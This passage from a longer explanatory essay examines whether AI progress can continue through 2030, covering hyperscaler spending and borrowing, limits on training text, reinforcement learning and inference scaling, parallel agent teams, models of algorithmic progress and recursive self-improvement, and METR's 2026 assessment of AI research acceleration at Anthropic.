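|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Until recently these companies could pay for data centres out of their ordinary profits. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), compares their operating cash flow with their capital spending. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations generated $401.7 billion and they spent $257.4 billion, leaving $144.3 billion. In the same months of 2026, their operations generated $498 billion and they spent $496.7 billion, leaving $1.3 billion. Capital spending had grown by 93% and operating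 cash flow by 24%.

If capital spending keeps growing faster than cash from operations, the companies will have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. All of them expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for 2027, with about $163 billion more going out than coming in. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects borrowing to increase by another $400 billion in 2027. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Neither bought back any shares in those nine months.

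Investors are less enthusiastic than the companies. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported results, although revenue from its cloud business, which rents out computing power, had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell by about 7%. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, and its shares rose in late trading.

### Can AI pay for its own growth?

The writer Ed Zitron thinks the money will run out. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) argues that AI needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself. Zitron uses an estimate that developers have planned 190 GW of data centres and a statement by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that each gigawatt costs $80–100 billion. He puts the total cost at $9.5–15 trillion, but multiplying those figures gives $15–19 trillion.

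Zitron estimates that companies issue barely $250 billion of data-centre debt a year, and that they would need to issue between $500 billion and $1 trillion. Banks already worry about holding too much of it. He also takes the recent share sales as a sign that loans are getting harder to find. Some of the largest customers have promised money that they don't yet earn. By his count, Anthropic has committed about $375 billion to chips and computing, which it can pay only if its revenue reaches the projected $174 billion a year by 2029.

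The 190 GW is a weak basis for the argument, because developers never build many of the projects they announce. At Huang's prices, $1 trillion a year pays for 10–12.5 GW, so building all 190 GW at that rate would take at least 15 years. Computing power can grow quickly even if most of these projects fail.

Huang's prices are a bigger problem for the most ambitious individual plans. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, which would pay for about 3 GW at those prices, but Musk wants to add 10 GW. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses the company's own numbers to put the cost of 10 GW at $225 billion or more, about a quarter of what Huang's prices imply. Either SpaceX builds far more cheaply than usual, or its 10 GW includes sites that won't yet be full of chips.

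The main reply to Zitron is that revenue is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current revenue projected over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. It would have to grow another 2.7-fold to reach $174 billion, a smaller multiple than in the first quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter. The cloud businesses that rent out computing power are also growing fast. Microsoft's grew by 48% in a year and Amazon's by 39%.

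Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic may be unusually successful, though, and some of the industry's demand depends on financial backing from its own suppliers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, and chipmakers including Nvidia are supporting Meta's sale of securities. If lenders lost confidence, the suppliers would lose customers and also be liable for those customers' debts.

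The reply is more convincing than the objection for 2027, since the companies have announced larger budgets and can still borrow, but it is much less convincing for 2030. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, have increased capital spending by about 70% a year. Continuing at that rate from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean $1.7 trillion in 2028, $2.9 trillion in 2029 and $4.9 trillion in 2030, or almost 5% of today's world economy. Spending will almost certainly grow more slowly than that before 2030 unless AI greatly increases economic growth. Spending has no fixed ceiling, because what companies can afford depends on how much money AI brings in. But funding can also stop much more suddenly than the supply of chips or power, since a loss of confidence could cut new orders within a few quarters.

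### Epoch's forecast for 2030 in hindsight

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest of the limits it examined, followed by chip production, where the main concerns were packaging and fast memory. It also examined whether there would be enough training data.

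Power at a single site has been easier to get than the study assumed. It expected sites of 1–5 GW by 2030, and Colossus 2 should be within that range by the end of 2026. Memory has become a more serious shortage. Money is also tighter, because the four largest spenders have used up the surplus that had paid for expansion. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still considers growth to 2030 feasible for all inputs. It lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

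The 2024 forecast could still come true if some of these problems slow growth. A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 400 times as large as the one for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 requires growth of about threefold a year, well below the recent fivefold.

For 2030, Nesov's much gloomier projection is close to Epoch AI's. He expects the $140 billion systems of 2028 to train models with about 5 × 10^28 operations. Two more years of 1.4-fold annual growth, with no increase in spending, would bring that to about 10^29. This is half of Epoch AI's figure, a gap of only about five months at the recent pace of fivefold growth a year. The main disagreement is about the 2030s, when computation would either keep growing severalfold a year because revenue from AI pays for it, or take almost seven years for each tenfold increase.

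## Data, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers can use computing power for pretraining, for reinforcement learning or for letting trained models think for longer. All three have diminishing returns. Pretraining also needs text, and the supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than data centre capacity.

### Why larger training runs need more text

The computation in a pretraining run is roughly:

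operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training a huge model on little text wastes computation, as does training a tiny model on a lot of text, so developers increase model size and the amount of text together. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, 100 times the computation is enough to train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

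DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022 put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that it may since have risen to 240. Meta measured about 40 for Llama 3. Many newer models also use a design called mixture of experts, which switches on only part of the model for each token. This saves computation, but it takes about three times as much text per active parameter when an eighth of the model is active, and six times as much when a thirty-second is. The text requirements then look like this:

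| Training run | Operations | Tokens at 120 per parameter | Tokens at 240 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 2028 | 5 × 10^28 | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2030, in Epoch AI's forecast | 2 × 10^29 | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

For comparison, two models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens respectively. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, without any filtering for quality.

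Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public human text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. In 2025, Nesov estimated that this would happen around 2029. Progress would continue after that, but larger training runs would have to reuse text or find a substitute, so extra computation would improve models less than it does with fresh text.

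One reader of Nesov's post explained that fresh text still helps after trillions of tokens because the world contains an enormous number of rare things, some of which may have appeared only a few times in a model's training data. Another reader objected that the usual scaling laws assume new text is as good as old, whereas developers have presumably used the best text first. If so, they will run short of good text before they run short of text overall. Any such shortage hadn't stopped pretraining from improving by 2026, judging by the sharp fall in OpenAI's perplexity scores.

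### Reusing, rewriting and replacing text

The easiest remedy is to train on the same text again. Nesov relies on experiments from 2023 in which about five passes over a dataset worked almost as well as one pass over five times as much text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would provide 200 trillion, half of what the 2026 model would need at the higher ratio. The 2028 model would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov doubts would work well.

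Those experiments used less than a trillion tokens. One reader suspected that today's datasets, which are at least 40 times as large, already repeat the same ideas in different words, so further passes would add less. However, in the same experiments, two passes over the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia gave better results than one pass over all of it.

Developers can also have a model write new training text. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this for Kimi K2 by having a model reword factual articles. Training once on ten rewordings of each article led to a score of 29% on a test of factual recall, compared with 24% after ten passes over the originals. Rewording makes facts easier to learn but doesn't add any, and models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer material.

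Video and audio are far more plentiful than text, and Nesov expects developers to turn to them if text runs short. A reader pointed out that predicting video is much harder, because the next token of text is one of perhaps 65,000 possibilities, while the next frame of a video has vastly more. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that people and animals predict the general features of what comes next instead of every detail, but in 2025 it was still unclear how to make a model do this efficiently. Present methods therefore make poor use of video data.

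### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

RL needs tasks and a way to score attempts, rather than text to imitate. The scorer can be a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. DeepSeek's method scores each attempt relative to the average of several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a right attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the right attempts count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to be ones that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

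Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models new abilities or mainly makes them use existing ones more reliably. Nesov cites a 2025 experiment that compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on a test before RL. RL raises that chance to 90% on six out of ten problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the model solves an average of 5% of the problems before RL and 54% after. With 100 attempts per problem, it solves over 99% before RL and 60% after.

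If RL only brings out abilities that the model already has, then pretraining limits how capable RL can make it. As further support for this view, Nesov mentions that training on just 1,000 worked solutions brought ordinary models close to ones trained with RL. But the models in the first experiment had only 150 to 450 steps of RL, and much longer training might create new abilities, as it did for the game-playing program AlphaZero.

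Checkable tasks also cost money to produce. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for web browsers or spreadsheets. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes benchmark gains partly to "billions of dollars" paid to experts for questions and example answers. Patel infers that the models generalise poorly, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He grants that building in common skills once can be efficient, but many jobs depend on company-specific skills that nobody will turn into a training environment.

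### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), argues that RL adds very little capability for the computation it uses. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate: the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

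A tenfold increase in RL therefore helps about as much as a threefold increase in thinking. Pretraining compute grew roughly a hundredfold between one GPT generation and the next. Ord estimates that getting the same improvement would take a thousandfold increase in thinking or a millionfold increase in RL. One reason is that pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, while RL gives it feedback only once for a long answer. By Ord's estimate, RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation.

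RL was still a bargain in 2024 and 2025, because it started from almost nothing. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1 and increases RL tenfold at each step:

| RL computation | Total training computation | Increase on previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

If Ord is right, each step brings about the same improvement, but the first requires 9% more computation and the last over 800% more. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord estimated that the computation used for RL had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, after which longer thinking would be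 the only way left to turn more computation into capability.

Ord's argument rests on a few charts from one company, OpenAI, mostly about one mathematics contest. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale. He also finds the expected pattern on tests of coding and science, where o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to perform as well. But he assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

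Critics can also reply that developers can improve the method instead of scaling it up a millionfold. A method that learned twice as much from each attempt would need half the compute, and companies have a strong incentive to look for one. A better pretrained model helps too, because it succeeds at harder tasks often enough for RL to work on them.

Later results count against Ord's conclusion about longer thinking, though less against his estimate for RL. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared successive models released between April 2025 and April 2026 under the same limits on thinking. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this comparison, and on four of them they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. Models were therefore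 getting better in ways that longer thinking can't explain.

Pretraining, which Ord considered stalled, also improved in 2026, so it is hard to tell how much RL contributed. Developers rarely publish the curves needed to test his 10,000-fold estimate, which remains plausible but unconfirmed.

### What longer thinking buys

The gain from inference compute varies widely between tasks. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much higher token limits than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly, and summarised their earlier work whenever it became too long to process at once. The table shows how much the average score rose from the highest commonly used limit to the new one. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

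| Benchmark | Token limit | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

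TerminalBench scores seem to gain little only because the benchmark's usual limit was already close to the new one. The figure for FrontierMath is rough, since the test used only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models. On those problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones mostly kept improving up to the limit.

Much of the benefit depends on knowing when an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, while a user without an answer key would have to pick one. The first 3 to 14 submissions produced 90% of the gain.

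Running agents for longer can also hurt their performance. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made agents continue when they tried to stop, and found that most improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, partly because the accumulated history led them to abandon correct answers.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) asked when it would be better to start again. They used 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code, where a program can score every attempt. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If one system makes ten independent attempts and another makes one, and all eleven are equally likely to be the best, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the first system. Every tenfold increase in independent attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points.

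At first, several agents learned from their earlier work and improved faster than they would have with fresh starts. By 100 million tokens, all four were still improving, but more slowly than they would have with fresh starts. On one puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens between three sessions scored 264 points higher than a single long session, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short sessions. In one programming contest, the agents levelled off within a day, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people go on learning about a problem in a way that current agents don't.

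Longer thinking also shifts spending from training to use. According to Ord, RL added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, but most of their improvement came from using about 30 times as many tokens, which makes every answer about 30 times as expensive. A company can spread the cost of training over billions of answers, but it pays for thinking each time. It may be willing to spend heavily on solving one famous problem but unable to offer ordinary customers the same amount of thinking. Record scores can therefore reflect more capability than most people can afford.

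### Many agents working in parallel

Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes such swarms as another way to turn computation into performance, at least up to a point. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, which earlier attempts at cooperation mostly lacked.

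Naam argued in October 2026 that adding agents brings some of the steepest diminishing returns in AI. He accepts that a thousand agents can finish a thousand separate jobs much faster than one can. But he thinks they help much less with harder problems, and that the gains there grow with the logarithm of the number of agents or even more slowly. Some forecasts of self-improving AI assume instead that twice as many AI researchers produce at least twice as much progress. Returns could fall well short of that and still be better than logarithmic. For example, if output grew as the number of agents to the power of 0.2, doubling output would take 32 times as many agents. Naam says that the data are thin, and that we can't tell from the number of agents OpenAI ran how much the additional ones contributed.

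In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 long tasks, from writing fast code for graphics chips to formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program picked the best result. When agents worked alone, 20 of them achieved 60–94% of the gain that about 100 brought. The researchers also tried putting all the agents in one team on four of the tasks, and on each of these a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64.

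Ten teams of ten agents scored on average 27% higher than 100 agents working alone, and the teams' advantage grew with the number of agents. On one proof task, the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. Sharing discoveries raises a team's average result, and running several teams preserves the chance that one will do unusually well. At equal cost, such teams also beat the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks, so good organisation can partly replace a more expensive model.

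These results support Naam's claim about diminishing returns, but the shape of the curve depends on the measure. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of many independent attempts improves like this:

| Attempts | Best score, in standard deviations above the average | Elo points above one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 400 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1,200 |
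| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1,600 |

Each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain in raw score than the one before, which Naam would call sub-logarithmic. The same attempts show steady logarithmic growth when measured in Elo points. The choice of fitted curve can also determine the conclusion. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve to the results of one to eight agents working on AI research for up to 72 hours, but its formula requires performance to level off below 100, so the fit can't show that a ceiling exists.

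Large numbers of attempts matter most for problems that one agent almost never solves. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 independent agents, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. The chance grows nearly in proportion to the number of agents until success becomes likely. This may be why swarms of agents suit famous mathematical problems, where a single correct proof is enough. But a problem that each agent is ten times less likely to solve needs ten times as many agents, and someone must be able to recognise the right answer.

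Agents may also get better at working together. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. Most groups chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence almost always did. Groups of a newer model, Mythos 5, were right about 85% of the time. Some of the losses Naam describes may therefore come from poor teamwork that training can correct, although better teamwork won't remove the diminishing returns to independent attempts.

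### One-off gains and continuing ones

The easiest gains can happen only once. Training on the available text five times instead of once is worth about as much as having five times the text, and further passes add less and less. RL could grow from a tiny share of training to about half while at most doubling the total cost, but beyond that, the total cost would rise almost in proportion to RL. Good teams and better ways of choosing between attempts also improve results at a given cost, and developers can adopt each improvement only once.

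The supply of checkable tasks has no fixed limit, since people and models can keep writing new ones. This favours mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, over work whose quality takes human judgment or years to assess. Better methods for rewriting text, learning from video or getting more out of each RL attempt could also extend progress, but someone would have to discover them first.

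Larger pretraining runs, further growth in RL and longer thinking all depend on computing power. If computing power stopped growing, a company could still afford more thinking as each token became cheaper. If only hardware improved, at 1.4-fold a year, it would take almost seven years before the same money bought ten times as much thinking. If better algorithms also cut the required computation to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for training, it would take about a year and a half.

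## Research ideas, and AI's part in producing them

Better algorithms could keep AI progress going after growth in computing power slows. But researchers need computing power to find and use better algorithms. AI systems now help with this research and could speed it up enough to offset slower growth in other inputs.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody can measure algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually attribute to it whatever improvement computing power doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the usual formula:

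C = A × T

C is capability, T is training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms. If a new model matches an older one with a ninth of the computation, A has risen ninefold. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an analysis of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and others. Over ten years, better algorithms made training more than 10,000 times as efficient, a gain of a little over 2.5-fold a year. The computation used grew about 10-million-fold, or 5-fold a year. Ho's team estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The threefold estimate by Genewein and colleagues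 is well within that interval.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they count all improvement not explained by added computation, which includes cleaner data, better network designs and any error in the computation figures. They also depend on how capability is measured, because benchmark scores include the benefit of RL and long reasoning, while tests of how well models predict text miss most of it. The older algorithm used for comparison matters too, because some new methods have a much larger advantage in large training runs than in small ones.

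### Gains that appear only at large scale

Suppose a new method is no better than the old one in a training run of 10^18 operations, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation:

| Operations with the new method | Computation the old method needs for the same result |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | the same |
| 10^20 | 4 times as much |
| 10^22 | 16 times as much |
| 10^24 | 64 times as much |
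| 10^26 | 256 times as much |

A university that tests the method at 10^20 operations finds a fourfold gain, while a frontier developer gets a 256-fold gain from the same method. Without any further discovery, the developer's gain grows by 62% a year if its training runs grow fivefold a year, but by only 11% if they grow 1.4-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that improvements that help equally at every scale account for only a minor share of past efficiency gains. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a well-known example of an improvement whose advantage over earlier designs grows with scale. Future gains may therefore also require ever more computation. The evidence comes from pretraining, so it applies less to RL or to better ways of using a trained model.

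The appendix of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training computation to make use of them. In effect, capability is the smaller of A and T:

C = min(A, T)

Suppose A and T both start at 100 and a burst of research raises A to 1,000. Capability rises tenfold at once under the usual formula, but under this one it doesn't change until T grows. The full benefit takes 1.4 years to arrive if training computation grows fivefold a year, and 6.8 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

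The truth is probably between the two formulas. Suppose growth in training compute drops from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, down from 15-fold, and a tenfold increase takes 19 months instead of ten. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, to about 1.26-fold a year, effective compute grows only about 1.8-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about four years.

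### Experiments also use computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and most ideas fail. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) divides the inputs to AI research into cognitive labour (thinking done by people or AI systems) and computing power for experiments. If the two are complements, a shortage of computing power limits what extra labour can achieve. If they are substitutes, researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run.

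How much this matters depends on how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose a company suddenly has ten times as much research labour but no more computing power, and gives the two equal weight:

| Relationship | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | × 5.5 | unlimited |
| Intermediate case (Cobb–Douglas) | × 3.2 | unlimited |
| Complements (elasticity of 0.5) | × 1.8 | × 2 |
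| Perfect complements | × 1 | × 1 |

In the Cobb–Douglas case, output is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and the inputs are complements when it is below 1.

It is hard to tell from past data which row is closest to real AI research, because developers have usually added staff and computers at the same time. A slowdown in computing power would affect experiments less abruptly than training runs, since a company could move some of its machines from training or customer service to research.

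### When progress feeds on itself

Economists often describe research with a model in which ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If research effort grows at a constant percentage rate, algorithms eventually improve at a constant percentage rate too. If effort stops growing, progress slows but never stops.

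AI changes the model by making research effort depend on earlier progress. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to A^φ, where φ shows how strongly better algorithms increase it. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φλ − β), which gives three cases:

- If φλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates.
- If φλ equals β, progress holds a steady exponential rate.
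- If φλ is less than β, progress fades unless something else, such as hiring or more computing power, keeps adding to research effort.

In the next table, the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before. The columns differ in how much each doubling increases the work researchers and AI systems do per month.

| Doubling | Work per month triples | Work per month doubles | Work per month grows 1.5-fold |
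|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third | 5 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Fourth | 4 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Fifth | 2 months | 12 months | 38 months |

AI helps in all three columns, so evidence that AI speeds up research isn't enough to show that progress will accelerate. The trend in the first column can't continue forever, because it implies infinitely many doublings within three years. Something outside the model would have to stop it.

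Computing power can determine which column applies. Suppose AI triples the available labour with each doubling, but experiments matter as much as labour and the computing power for them stays fixed. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the work done per month then grows by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.7. This is less than the twofold growth needed, so progress fades.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for several of these possibilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says that Anthropic hasn't reached that point. Others use the term for any feedback from AI capability to AI research, or only for feedback strong enough to cause acceleration. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes how such a process might lead to an "intelligence explosion",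 in which capable models develop even more capable ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how strong the feedback is and avoids using "recursive self-improvement" in a technical sense. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, training computation or experiments, and AI skills that help with research but little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates very loose, so the paper's model doesn't yet show whether an acceleration would last or fizzle out.

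### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* contains a German translation. Anthropic gave METR its forecasts for future models and internal data on pretraining, RL, training computation and benchmark results, and METR interviewed the employees responsible. The data covered three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, finished training between July and October.

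METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

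METR also made a broader judgement, using evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range reflects the team's subjective uncertainty, although Zvi calls it a confidence interval. The statistical interval for the benchmark trend is 1.5 to 2.8. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

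METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

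METR found no evidence that algorithmic progress, training computation, computing power for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This counts against the view that a lack of computing power for experiments already cancels out the benefit of AI researchers. But METR changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Its 12-month outlook also provides little evidence about the slower growth in computing power that could begin between 2028 and 2031.

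Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where redactions affected them, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

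Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, concluding that the report didn't adequately support its claim about AI research and development. Among other things, it objected to a staff survey's small sample and wording. This record makes METR's judgement more credible, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

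### Other explanations for the speed-up

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the speed-up probably happened because money and other inputs were growing faster. They don't settle what share of it AI contributed. METR's finding about training computation doesn't fully rebut this explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Most of the reasoning behind this view is redacted.

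In the research model, a lasting acceleration requires inputs to grow at a faster percentage rate than before. If inputs have always doubled every year and still do, progress should continue at the same rate, even if spending is high. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic's experiments and staff grew at a faster rate after October 2025 than before.

Part of the increase may come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, as Naam argues. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The frontier ECI partly supports them, since it rose at close to its usual rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. But it is based on public models, so it can't capture a recent acceleration that is so far visible mainly in unreleased ones.

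The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Zvi reports that it was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its newest internal models. In an informal reanalysis, dprkay left out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that the data fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mythos began a new, larger family of models, so a jump there needn't reflect faster research. The acceleration in this version is still substantial, but smaller than METR's.

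METR could also have underestimated the change. It found signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI has sometimes understated practical improvements.

### How much faster are the researchers?

To double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

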